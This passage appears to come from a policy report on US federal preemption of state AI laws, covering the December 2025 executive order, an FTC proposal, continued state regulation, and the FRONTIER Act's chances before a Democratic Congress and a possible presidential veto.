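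As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission proposed in July that federal law already displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict, which EPIC disputes. States have mostly kept regulating AI, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so despite Trump's warning.

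The FRONTIER Act went to House committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), but any bill still has to survive a presidential veto (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a national minimum that lets California and New York demand more gives AI companies little of the uniformity they wanted. Trahan's change, which makes the bill easier for pessimists and moderates to support, therefore also makes it harder for Trump to sign.
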